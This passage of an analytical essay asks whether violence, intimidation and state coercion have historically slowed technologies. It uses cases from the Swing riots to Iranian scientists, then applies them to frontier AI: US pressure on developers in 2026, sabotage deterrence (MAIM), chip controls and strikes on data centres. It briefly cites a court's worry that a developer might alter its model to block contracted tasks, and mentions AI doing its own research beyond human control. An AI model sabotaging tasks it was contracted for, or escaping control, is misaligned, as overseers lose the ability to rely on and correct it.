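The historian Eric Hobsbawm wrote in 1952 that the destruction of threshing machines was probably the most effective machine-breaking of all, because the machines "did not return on anything like the old scale". The 2019 revision of *Rage Against the Machines* (Voth and Caprettini, 2017) tested this claim. It searched newspaper advertisements from eight years between 1832 and 1853 for threshing and mowing machines, and compared parishes by their distance from the nearest machine-breaking. A parish at an average distance from a riot adopted 42% more machines than a parish that had one, which means the parish with the riot adopted about 30% fewer.

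Voth and Caprettini also found that, in the ten years after the riots, a parish at an average distance had a third more patent holders than an affected parish. However, this comparison leaves out parishes near 15 manufacturing centres, where inventors registered about three quarters of the country's patents. Even if the riots discouraged rural inventors, most British invention was happening elsewhere.

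The result for machines is also open to doubt, because advertisements are a poor record of who owned one. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those parishes had appeared in earlier advertisements that mentioned the machines. After the riots, a nervous farmer might also have kept a machine but stopped advertising it.

Farmers near the riots also had less to gain from machines. Many of these parishes had more workers than winter jobs, which kept wages low. Parishes had to support their own unemployed residents, so a farmer who replaced labourers with a machine could end up paying to support them through local taxes. Voth and Caprettini studied only parishes within 35 kilometres of an attack in order to compare similar places, but this can't remove every difference between the parishes.

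Caprettini and Voth's published article, *Rage against the Machines* (2020), leaves the slowdown out of its main text. It focuses instead on the machines' effect on unrest, and finds that riots were about twice as likely in parishes with threshing machines (26.1%) as in those without (13.6%). The journal only prints short articles, so Caprettini and Voth may have dropped the slowdown for lack of space. Still, that finding hasn't had the same scrutiny as the rest of their work.

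I think the riots probably slowed the adoption of threshing machines locally, perhaps for a couple of decades, until better steam-powered machines became common. But it took thousands of incidents, and farmers gave up a fairly small profit by going without the machines.

### When the banks left Huntingdon

In 1999, activists launched Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty (SHAC), a campaign to close Huntingdon Life Sciences, a British company that tested drugs and chemicals on animals for other firms. Some participants protested lawfully, while others committed crimes. Two of the company's executives were attacked in 2001, and employees and their families received threats, but nobody was killed.

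Similar campaigns in the 1990s had already closed several small businesses that bred animals for research, including a beagle kennel in 1997 and a cat farm in 1999. Huntingdon was much larger, and it nearly closed too. *The Dynamics of Restraint in the Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty Campaign* (Ellefsen and Busher, 2020) reports that over 250 companies cut ties with it during the campaign.

The Royal Bank of Scotland was among them, and its withdrawal brought Huntingdon close to bankruptcy in January 2001. American investors then agreed to rescue it. According to the Progress Educational Trust, the bank wrote off £11 million of debt after the government intervened, and Britain's financial regulator, unusually, let the new investors remain anonymous. The home secretary gave the local police at least £1 million extra. According to Times Higher Education, Prime Minister Tony Blair warned that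 drug companies would take their research abroad if the laboratory closed.

By July, Huntingdon was again close to collapse. The Bank of England normally serves only government departments and commercial banks, but the Department of Trade and Industry set aside one of its accounts there for Huntingdon. The Independent's *Bank of England agrees to bail out animal testing company* reported that the account would handle more than £100 million in receipts and payments a year, and that Huntingdon had warned it would otherwise have to leave the country.

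The following year, after demonstrations outside its offices, Huntingdon's insurance broker withdrew as well. The government provided insurance itself, which it had never done for a commercial firm except against terrorism, according to Liability Risk and Insurance's *Huntingdon bail-out*. The trade secretary, Patricia Hewitt, told Parliament that commercial damage to the industries Huntingdon served would have "a very serious impact" on British research (Hansard, *HC Deb 17 December 2002*). A month later she said that Huntingdon was repaying the full cost of the banking and insurance (Hansard, *HC Deb 27 January 2003*). So although the state took on some risk, it mostly provided a bank and an insurer that wouldn't give in to pressure, which Huntingdon couldn't buy elsewhere at the time.

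The campaign never again came as close to winning. Parliament created new offences in 2005 to protect animal research organisations, police arrested 32 people across Europe in 2007, and courts jailed SHAC's leaders in 2009. SHAC ended its campaign in 2014, blaming government repression. Prosecutors had put the cost of damage and security at £12.6 million, according to The Independent's *Animal rights group ends 15-year campaign against experiments at Huntingdon*. Huntingdon was still in business, though its latest published accounts showed a marginal profit on a turnover of £73 million.

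Andrew Gay, one of the executives whom attackers had assaulted, later said that Huntingdon's research business had grown "in line with the market" even at the height of the campaign. He had an interest in saying so, but animal research in Britain didn't shrink. According to Home Office statistics, scientific procedures on animals rose from about 2.7 million in 2000 to about 4.1 million in 2013, largely because scientists were breeding more genetically modified mice.

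Gay also told BioPharma-Reporter (2015) that much of the research had gone on "behind closed doors". This fits Miller's prediction that threatened organisations become more secretive. But Gay said British researchers had become far more open by 2015, by which time the threat had faded.

In 2004, Cambridge abandoned its plans for a primate research centre because of rising costs, including the cost of security. In the same year, the contractor building Oxford's new animal laboratory withdrew. Construction stopped for about 16 months, but the laboratory opened in 2008. Intimidation could evidently stop an individual project or delay it by a year or two, even while animal research in the country was growing.

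Ellefsen (2021) argues in *The Unintended Consequences* that the state's repression made things worse for some of the companies it was supposed to protect, radicalised some activists and discouraged lawful protest.

Britain is still extending this protection. In December 2025, a minister told a parliamentary committee that protests were threatening the country's "sovereign capability" to produce vaccines. The minister also cited the life sciences sector's 350,000 jobs and almost £150 billion in annual turnover.

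Since 12 February 2026, life sciences sites in England and Wales have counted as key national infrastructure, and people who deliberately or recklessly disrupt them face up to 12 months in prison. Parallel Parliament's *Draft Public Order Act 2023 (Interference With Use or Operation of Key National Infrastructure) Regulations 2025* (2025) records the debate on this change.

Magee and Newbrook (2026), in *Life sciences designated key national infrastructure in England and Wales*, insist that the change doesn't affect peaceful protest. The charity Animal Aid disagrees, and the High Court has allowed it to challenge the rules, according to Landmark Chambers. The same UK government published a strategy in November 2025, *Replacing animals in science*, that works towards phasing out animal testing, so a state can protect an industry from force while planning to replace it.

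### Clinics and crops that moved elsewhere

Violence against American abortion clinics offers the best statistical evidence on where an activity moves when the people doing it are threatened. Attackers have murdered 11 people since 1993. In *Aftershocks*, Jacobson and Royer (2010) studied more than 300 serious attacks between 1973 and 2003. They compared each affected county before and after an attack, and used other counties to account for national trends.

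In the counties where attacks happened, the number of abortion providers relative to the population fell by 6–9%, and the abortion rate fell by 8–9%. The declines lasted for several years. They weren't larger where the property damage was greater, which suggests that fear played a part as well as the physical loss of clinics. The largest clinics hardly declined, perhaps because they could afford repairs and extra security. Jacobson and Royer estimated a far larger effect for murders and attempted murders, but it rests on only three incidents and is very imprecise.

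Much of the decline came from abortions moving to neighbouring counties, where the rise offset about two-thirds of the fall. The data are also compatible with a complete offset. If a county's clinics performed 1,000 abortions a year, an 8.5% fall would mean 85 fewer, but about 57 of those would take place in neighbouring counties. That leaves a net fall of 28, or less than 3%, and some of those women may have travelled further.

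Birth records support this. Births to women in the affected counties rose by about 1% seven to eleven months after an attack, then returned to normal. That increase accounts for only about a tenth of the fall in abortions there. So the attacks led some women to give birth and made many others travel for abortions, but they didn't close the market that the attackers wanted to eliminate.

These averages can hide severe local effects. George Tiller was the only abortion provider in Wichita, Kansas, when an anti-abortion extremist murdered him in 2009. His family closed the clinic, and the city had no abortion clinic until 2013. Government protection can also weaken. The National Abortion Federation's *2025 Violence & Disruption Report* criticises Donald Trump for pardoning 23 people convicted under the law that protects access to clinics, and his Department of Justice for enforcing that law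 only in "extraordinary circumstances".

Work on genetically modified (GM) crops changed much more. Researchers in the European Union gave notice of about 153 field trials a year between 1991 and 2001 (1,687 in total), but only about 51 a year between 2002 and 2018 (868 in total), according to *The more favorable attitude of the citizens toward GMOs*.

Activists destroyed many trials during this period. ISAAA's *GM Research Vandalized in Europe* (2010) reports that the French biologist Marcel Kuntz listed more than 70 acts of vandalism against public research in Germany, Britain, France and Switzerland, some involving threats or violence against people. ISAAA's *Field Trials Destroyed in Germany* reports that around half of German trials were destroyed in 2009. ISAAA promotes agricultural biotechnology, so it has a reason to emphasise the damage, but losses on that scale would discourage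 researchers from planning trials.

Public opinion and the law helped the vandals a great deal. American GM soya first reached Europe during the "mad cow" crisis, when many people had stopped trusting the food industry. *GMO case in France* (2020) describes a front page from November 1996 that warned readers to "Beware of mad soya". Supermarkets began removing GM ingredients from their own-brand food, and European governments stopped approving new crops for several years. According to *Worldwide study on field trials of biotechnological crops*, the EU has authorised only one maize and one potato for cultivation since 1998, and the potato is no longer on sale. Developers have little reason to run field trials of crops that farmers will never be allowed to grow.

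The Italian state acted against GM crops without help from vandals. In 2018, the authorities destroyed a field of GM maize belonging to Giorgio Fidenato, a farmer who had defied a national ban. *The history of GM crops in Italy* credits farmers and scientists with persuading the government to allow trials of newer gene-edited plants after two decades. Vandals have destroyed some recent Italian trials, as *How to eat an idea* notes, but they are now working against government policy.

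GM crops flourished outside Europe. Farmers in 24 countries grew 189.8 million hectares of them in 2017, according to *Impacts of the EU GMO regulatory framework for plant genome editing*, and European countries imported some of the harvest for food and animal feed. The German company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina in 2012, citing a lack of acceptance in Europe. Opponents kept most GM crops out of European fields for a generation, more because of regulation than vandalism, but they didn't stop the technology.

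### The nuclear plant at Lemóniz

The strongest example of intimidation stopping a project is the Lemóniz nuclear plant, near Bilbao in northern Spain. The electricity company Iberduero began building two reactors there in 1972. ETA, an armed group that wanted an independent Basque state, murdered five people who worked on the plant: three construction workers in 1978 and 1979, the chief engineer in 1981 and the project's director in 1982. Iberduero stopped work after the last murder, when the first reactor was nearly complete, and neither reactor ever produced electricity.

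But the project was in trouble for other reasons. More than 100,000 people had marched against it in Bilbao in 1977. Spanish electricity companies had planned too many reactors and were deeply in debt, and demand was growing more slowly than they had expected. In 1984, a new Socialist government suspended work on five unfinished reactors. Two were at Lemóniz, but the other three were in parts of Spain where ETA had no comparable campaign. The government made the suspensions permanent in 1994, and customers paid for the abandoned reactors through their electricity bills until 2015.

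Lemóniz might therefore have closed without the murders. I doubt its first reactor would have closed, though, because Spain finished other reactors that were well advanced, six of which began supplying electricity between 1983 and 1988. ETA's achievement was also limited, since Spanish nuclear power grew substantially after Iberduero left Lemóniz.

For a resident who feared living next to a reactor, though, moving nuclear power elsewhere was a real success.

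### Attacks on scientists

Four scientists linked to Iran's nuclear programme were murdered between 2010 and 2012, and a fifth, Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, in November 2020. Iran and most outside observers blamed Israel. That would make the killings state coercion rather than intimidation, but they are still a severe test of whether a programme can replace its experts.

Iran had fewer than 9,000 centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium) installed at the beginning of 2010 and about 19,000 by late 2013. Fereydoon Abbasi, a scientist who survived an attack in 2010, became head of the country's atomic energy agency a few months later. The programme might have grown even faster without the killings of scientists, and nobody can measure how many people refused to join it. But any slowdown was too small to prevent rapid growth.

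Days after Fakhrizadeh's death, Iran's parliament passed a law requiring more highly enriched uranium and threatening to restrict inspections. Politicians had already drafted the law and were also angry about American sanctions, so the murder probably hastened the decision rather than causing it. By contrast, under a 2015 agreement with six world powers, Iran removed about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges and gave up nearly all its enriched uranium. That agreement also involved coercion, since sanctions had helped bring Iran into negotiations, but it offered Iran something in return and allowed inspectors to check the result. It began to break down after the United States left in 2018.

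In June 2025, Israel killed more than a dozen Iranian nuclear scientists during a war in which it and the United States also bombed nuclear sites. The damage to the sites makes it impossible to isolate the effect of losing the scientists.

Theodore Kaczynski, known as the Unabomber, wanted industrial society to collapse. Between 1978 and 1995, he killed three people in the United States and injured 23 others, including a computer scientist and a geneticist. Computing and genetics had some of their most productive years during and just after his attacks. The Human Genome Project ran from 1990 to 2003, and the internet became a mass medium.

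Kaczynski did win one concession. In September 1995, The Washington Post printed his manifesto, sharing the cost with The New York Times, after he promised to stop killing if they published it. His brother recognised the ideas, and the FBI arrested Kaczynski seven months after publication. Like the groups that Abrahms studied, he drew attention but did not achieve his aims.

### How the cases compare

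The table gives rough judgements on the four conditions, with frontier AI at the end for comparison:

| Case | Profit at stake | State support | Other sites or firms | Independent reasons to stop | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luddites | High | Strong | Many | Few | Machines spread |
| Swing riots | Modest | Strong | Many | Cheap labour | Perhaps slower locally for decades |
| Huntingdon | High for its customers | Strong from 2001 | Several, some abroad | Few | Company survived |
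| Abortion clinics | Modest | Varied | Many, but not everywhere | Political opposition | Services mostly moved |
| GM crops in Europe | Low after public rejection | Weak | Many abroad | Strong | Declined in Europe, grew elsewhere |
| Lemóniz | Falling | Strong, then withdrawn | Many | Strong | Abandoned |
| Iranian scientists | Low | Very strong | Many other experts | Sanctions | Programme grew |
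| Unabomber | High | Strong | Thousands | Almost none | No visible effect |
| Frontier AI | Very high | Strong | Several, in two main countries | Some | – |

The two clearest declines, at Lemóniz and in European GM crops, happened where there were strong reasons to stop apart from the intimidation, and where the state withdrew its support or had never given much. Where the state was determined to continue, even repeated murders didn't stop the work. Iran's nuclear programme also shows that work can continue without high profits if a government wants it badly enough.

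This pattern is suggestive, but eight cases are too few to show which condition matters most. Four conditions that are each present or absent can combine in 16 ways, so at least half the combinations have no example. The conditions also tend to occur together, because governments like to support profitable industries and investors like industries that governments support.

### Which cases resemble frontier AI?

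Huntingdon is the closest match for a frontier developer under threat. It depended on outside finance and had international customers, and the government believed that losing it would send valuable research abroad. American officials, who see AI as a contest with China, would have even stronger reasons to rescue a frontier developer. Trump has already ordered agencies to help protect developers, whereas British ministers had to improvise.

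Huntingdon's turnover for all of 2012 was less than Anthropic's average daily revenue in the third quarter of 2026. One bank's decision could nearly bankrupt Huntingdon, but frontier developers raise money from many investors, including some of their own suppliers.

Frontier AI is also easier to move than most of the other threatened activities. A woman whose local clinic had closed had to travel to another county, and a plant scientist who moved abroad had to start again in different soil and weather. A business that loses access to one AI model can often switch to another without relocating. This makes displacement more likely than in any of the older cases, at least for AI that several developers can supply.

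The main way AI could be more vulnerable than these technologies is that it has few frontier developers, compared with thousands of farms or hundreds of clinics. The historical cases are therefore weaker evidence that AI development would survive the loss of several developers at once than that it would survive the loss of one. The Iranian programme is probably the best comparison, since it also relied on a limited number of experts, and it trained or promoted others.

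GM crops are a better comparison for public opposition. *Go Mobilize*, an essay on what people who want to pause AI can learn from GM protests, argues that campaigns aimed directly at AI companies are unlikely to stop development, because AI developers respond less to short-term profit than biotechnology companies did. That seems true of the developers' own ambitions, but they now rely more on shareholders and lenders, who may care about short-term profit even if the founders don't.

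The independent reasons to stop could also become stronger. If investors lost faith in AI while voters demanded strict limits on it, frontier AI would start to resemble Lemóniz more than Huntingdon. Development might then slow sharply, and if an attack came around the same time, many people would credit the attackers with a decision that governments and investors were already close to making.

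## Can governments coerce developers where private groups cannot?

A government's threat differs from a private group's mainly because a government can apply it to every company in its territory at once. In the five-firm contest, raising every firm's costs reduced total effort more than four times as much as raising one firm's costs. A government can also keep up the pressure for years through licences, contracts and courts, and it can offer terms so that a company knows how to end it.

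Governments may not want to slow AI down, even if they can. The US government put direct pressure on leading developers several times in 2026, first for fewer limits on military use and later for more control over new models or dangerous discoveries. It never asked for a general slowdown. It also dealt with only one or two companies each time, so it gave up much of its advantage over private groups.

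### The Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use"

By early 2026, Anthropic had loosened its terms for national-security work, but its contracts still banned the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives a timeline based on a later court opinion. In January, Pete Hegseth told the Department of War to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February, he met Dario Amodei and gave Anthropic three days to accept similar wording. Anthropic refused a day before the deadline.

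Hegseth and Trump went much further than cancelling a contract. Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth ordered military contractors to stop doing any business with the company, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026). Hegseth then formally declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, using an authority that Bloomberg's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud* (2026) describes as normally reserved for foreign adversaries.

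The contract at risk was worth $200 million, little more than Anthropic earned on an average day in the third quarter. Losing contractors and nervous private customers could cost it far more. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

Hegseth had made the designation under two laws, and the courts disagreed about them. In August, Judge Rita Lin struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views, and blocked Trump's ban and the order to contractors. Lin noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after the designation, which was inconsistent with a real fear that the company would sabotage its own software (Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026)). A week later, a senior Pentagon official said the label still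 applied (the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026)).

On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude to stop it from performing tasks the department considered necessary and allowed by contract (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). In October, Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*), arguing that the ruling puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

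In this case, the government pushed for more military use and attacked safety restrictions that the developer had set itself. By October, Anthropic still had not given in. But the government could remove Claude from its systems and buy from someone else, and Hegseth had given Anthropic six months to hand its work over to another provider. Replacement helps a government that wants fewer restrictions, because it needs only one capable supplier to agree.

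The dispute also didn't stop Anthropic from growing rapidly or selling a record amount of shares in November. It might have grown faster without the designation, but a hostile government with legal powers evidently didn't damage it enough to force it out of the AI race.

### Holding back new models

On 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving foreigners anywhere in the world, including its own foreign staff, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export controls unprecedented. A June article in Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone that night. It did so because it couldn't reliably check users' nationalities in real time, according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude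 Fable 5* (2026).

The government didn't publish the order, so outsiders found its legal basis hard to judge (Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*). But Anthropic had officials to negotiate with. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick soon allowed limited access to Mythos, saying that the company's work with the government had "yielded significant progress" (Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026)). The Commerce Department ended the directive on 30 June (Digital Policy Alert), after 18 days.

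Before those 18 days ended, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI planned to start with 20 partners, and Altman told employees the government was approving access customer by customer, according to Quartz (2026).

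Another June article in Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary. But OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic and probably didn't need an explicit threat. Frightening one company may therefore influence its rivals more when a government does it, because the rivals know the government could do the same to them.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 widely on 9 July. Altman said the company had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with the administration (Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026)).

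In both cases the state wanted more control. It delayed wide access by about two weeks for OpenAI and 18 days for Anthropic, while a leading model usually keeps its lead for about seven weeks. It didn't order either company to stop training its next model, so the delays probably affected customers more than they affected progress at the frontier. But the companies changed what they released and who could use it first, which no known threat from a private person has achieved.

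The administration was divided over how far to go. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned that restricting access to America's best models would undermine the strategy of winning the race through innovation. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that officials privately admitted that leaving developers alone had become untenable. By late summer the White House was showing developers a draft framework for testing frontier models. It called the framework voluntary, but Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2* describes it as mandatory in practice.

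Developers asked for more general rules. Amodei wants a federal agency that can block a release, Hassabis wants an industry-funded standards body under federal supervision, and Altman wants an American-led international forum that certifies companies and countries. The contest suggests that a developer has less to fear from a rule that also binds its rivals. But Axios also reports that critics worry large companies would cope easily with certification while start-ups and open-source developers would struggle.

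In December, the US government tried to restrict research itself. The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks the government's codes, asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research, according to a New York Times report cited in Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The agency reportedly wanted any further work done by a small team that coordinated with it. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found, which they say pose no immediate threat to the public.

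In their reply, *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause. The NSA wanted more control and a slower pace in one field, but publicly it has obtained only some of the control. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. Even if a government can bind every American developer, foreign developers could still make the same discoveries.

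### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states could deter each other's most dangerous AI projects by threatening to sabotage them, even without legal power over each other's developers. It calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), after the "mutual assured destruction" of nuclear strategy.

The argument begins with the belief that a country with sole control of superintelligence could dominate every other country, perhaps even by making their nuclear weapons useless. A rival that believed this would see the project as a threat to its survival and would rather disrupt it than wait. If the first country expected that response, it would have a reason not to start.

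Dan Hendrycks and Adam Khoja of the Center for AI Safety defended the idea in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They argue that the clearest trigger for action is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves. It could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one. It is also a plausible way for people to lose control of AI, which would endanger the developer's allies as well as its enemies.

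Rivals would have to notice a recursion early enough to respond. Spying might give them some warning, but Hendrycks and Khoja also want countries to agree on ways of verifying what happens in data centres. They recommend an "escalation ladder" of responses that starts mildly, so that a country gets warnings before anyone does anything drastic. They also want countries to avoid hardening their AI projects against sabotage in ways that rivals could see as a major escalation.

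Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat to strike back after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state would act before its rival had superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore think identifying the saboteur matters less. They hope MAIM will last for some years, until countries can move to a more stable system based on verification.

A little algebra shows when the threat should work. Let W be the value of dominance, C the extra loss a country suffers if a rival sabotages its attempt, and q the chance that the rival notices and succeeds in time. If holding back is worth 0, the attempt is worth (1 − q)W − qC, and the threat deters it when:

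q > W / (W + C)

If C is as large as W, a 50% chance of sabotage is enough. But Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND object that a country which halts its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. C, the extra loss from sabotage, would then be small. If it is only a tenth of W, the rival needs a 91% chance of success. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that threats should focus on especially risky methods, such as a recursion, to push countries towards safer ones. A country that could keep the rest of its AI industry by avoiding a recursion would have more to lose from sabotage.

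Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that the trigger would be clear enough. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, they point out that AI development has no equivalent of a missile launch. A country could move towards superintelligence in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. Outsiders might also fail to see the work or misjudge what a new system can do. This is the main objection in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*.

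David Abecassis, another critic, argues that a recursion might take only days or weeks, which would leave rivals no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections range from months to years. They also think vague limits can deter, just as uncertainty about how the United States would respond deters a major attack on the power grid.

A threat also has to be one that its maker would carry out. Suppose that a country thinks there is a probability b that its rival is about to dominate it. Sabotage would prevent this with probability s, but would start a nuclear war with probability r. If nuclear war is five times as bad as domination, sabotage is worth the risk only when:

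b × s > 5r

With r at 10%, a country that is certain sabotage would work has to be more than 50% sure of the danger. If sabotage has only an even chance of working, it isn't worth the risk even for a country that is completely sure of the danger. These invented numbers illustrate why Wildeford and Delaney treat doubts about success and fear of escalation as serious problems. Wildeford and Delaney also note that a country could respond to a threat of sabotage by protecting its projects and promising massive retaliation, and that this isn't obviously riskier than MAIM without clear limits.

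*Refining MAIM*, from Yudkowsky's institute MIRI, points out that all this works only if outsiders can detect and interrupt AI development at some level of progress, and if interrupting it there prevents smarter-than-human AI.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that many of these dangers, such as poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs, come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They have a point, but the same dangers make it less likely that MAIM would lead to restraint. MAIM could describe quite accurately how frightened governments will behave and still not stop any of them from building superintelligence.

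### A negotiated slowdown

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit best known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, proposed a deal instead. Its Plan A, published in July 2026, would delay superintelligence until 2040 (Axios' *First look*, 2026). The plan centers on a system for regulating AI jointly with China. In its scenario, American officials conclude after a series of alarming models that they are losing control, but their analysts insist that China would carry on if the United States slowed down alone (Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*).

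In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the plan's main authors, calls it the least bad plan he knows of. The two countries would check each other's compliance, make AI development radically transparent and spread the benefits of AI widely. He thinks alignment is probably solvable with enough time. Even during the "slowdown", change would be dramatic by ordinary standards, and the economy could double in size every year.

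The blog Planned Obsolescence describes Plan A as an arms-control deal and the basic idea as old and simple. Such a deal has an important advantage over one-sided pressure because each country slows down only if the other does too. In the pacing models, this often made restraint worthwhile, provided each side could see what the other was doing.

Getting governments to sign is the hard part. Trump's June memorandum promised a lasting American lead, which is close to the opposite of what the plan asks for. MAIM and Plan A also depend on officials believing that superintelligence is dangerous enough to justify concessions. Threats may help persuade a reluctant government to negotiate, as Hendrycks and Khoja expect, but they may also convince it that the other side can't be trusted.

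### What have chip controls done to China?

The longest test of outside pressure on AI developers began in October 2022, when the US Commerce Department barred exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. The controls affect the whole Chinese industry, so one Chinese developer can't buy the chips that another is denied.

US pressure on Nvidia over chip exports to China hasn't been steady. Nvidia designed weaker chips to fit within the export limits, and the Commerce Department tightened the limits a year later. In April 2025, the department restricted the H20, another chip designed for China. That summer, the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell it in return for 15% of the revenue. In December 2025, Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200 too. A government can keep up a threat for longer than a private group can, but only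 if its goals stay the same.

There is decent evidence that the controls held some Chinese developers back. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was the company's problem and that money never had been. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had delayed a model after struggling to train it on chips from Huawei, China's main AI chip designer. In June 2025, the American official in charge of the controls told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year.

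The controls also increased China's incentive to make its own chips. Beijing had wanted to do this for years and set up its first state chip fund in 2014, but the controls gave Chinese companies a strong reason to buy from domestic suppliers whose chips were worse. In August 2023, Huawei released a phone with an advanced processor made in China, which surprised many people in Washington. By 2025, Chinese regulators were discouraging companies from buying even the chips that Nvidia was allowed to sell them. The 344-billion-yuan fund of 2024 and the "extraordinary measures" in the new five-year plan are consistent with this push for domestic chips, although nobody knows how much China would have spent without the controls.

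It's much harder to say how much the controls delayed Chinese AI. The United States has received about seven times as much AI computing power as China since 2022. If computing power doubled every year, a sevenfold gap would equal nearly three years of growth. Yet Moonshot AI's best model was about three months behind the best public closed models in December 2026.

Critics can argue that the controls achieved little, since Chinese companies nearly caught up anyway. Supporters can reply that without the controls China might have drawn level or pulled ahead. The gap in computing power can't settle the question, because American companies also spend far more on data centres. The gap in models can't either, because Chinese developers can learn from American models, and American companies may have better ones they haven't released.

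Smuggling also makes it hard for outsiders to know how many AI chips Chinese developers have. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand into China in 2024.

American officials also worry about the popularity of China's open-weight models. According to Mowshowitz, the White House considered banning them, and Lutnick met American developers to discuss how to catch up. The controls probably limited how much AI China could train and run, perhaps by a lot, but China stayed in the race, and its government probably became more determined to succeed because of them.

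Chip exports have been more effective as leverage where the other country could gain by agreeing. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) promised to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres in return for Nvidia chips and other technology, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). In 2026, the Trump administration let certain companies in the UAE buy advanced chips without asking for permission each time. The deal changed whom the UAE worked with, but it helped speed up data-centre construction in both countries.

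### When data centres came under fire

The United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, and Iran retaliated against Gulf countries that host American forces. On 1 March, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres. Amazon confirmed in a March article in Fortune (2026) that two in the UAE were hit directly and that a drone landing nearby damaged the third, in Bahrain. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that the Uptime Institute, which studies data-centre reliability, considers this the first confirmed military attack on one of the largest cloud providers.

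In July, satellite images showed damage to two Amazon data centres in Bahrain after Iran said it had struck them (Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues, *Middle East’s data centre push endures under the cloud of war*).

The March strikes disrupted banking, payments and consumer services across the region, and Amazon advised customers to consider moving their work out of the Middle East, according to CSIS's *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI*. In May, EnterpriseAM reported that Amazon's UAE data centre was still down after two and a half months. Shipping blockades also delayed hardware deliveries, according to the broadcaster DW.

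Gulf governments kept building anyway. State-backed companies kept working on a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, and the campus's builder still expected to deliver the first 200 megawatts in the last quarter of 2026. Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, planned to raise an initial $2.5 billion for its data centres and said its programme of more than six gigawatts was on schedule. The investment company Brookfield confirmed a $20 billion partnership with Qatar. In July, Abu Dhabi's MGX raised $49 billion for AI deals, one of the largest such funds ever.

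An adviser to data-centre operators told Fattah and colleagues that the war had not deterred local investors, but that some international investors preferred to wait while others carried on almost as before. Amazon still announced up to 50 megawatts of new capacity in Saudi Arabia by 2028, and Microsoft confirmed that its Saudi data centres would open to customers in November. OpenAI has pulled back from some of its other international projects, so any hesitation it shows in the Gulf might have little to do with the war.

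Soliman (2026), writing for the Middle East Institute in May, argues that Iran meant the strikes to create doubt about the Gulf's AI plans and that they failed. The spending since then mostly supports him. But announcing a project commits a company to little, and large data centres take years to build, so cancellations could still come. Aalok Mehta of CSIS, quoted in The Next Web, expects future data centres in the region to cost more and take longer.

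A company that sells protective equipment told Fattah and colleagues that hardening a data centre adds about 5–7% to its cost. In the earlier example of the four largest technology companies, this would raise the annual payment about as much as an increase in investors' required return from 10% to 12%. Insurance would add more. Real military strikes have therefore made building in one region noticeably more expensive, but these costs don't apply to data centres in Texas or Inner Mongolia. Iran was also retaliating in a war and made no demands of AI developers.

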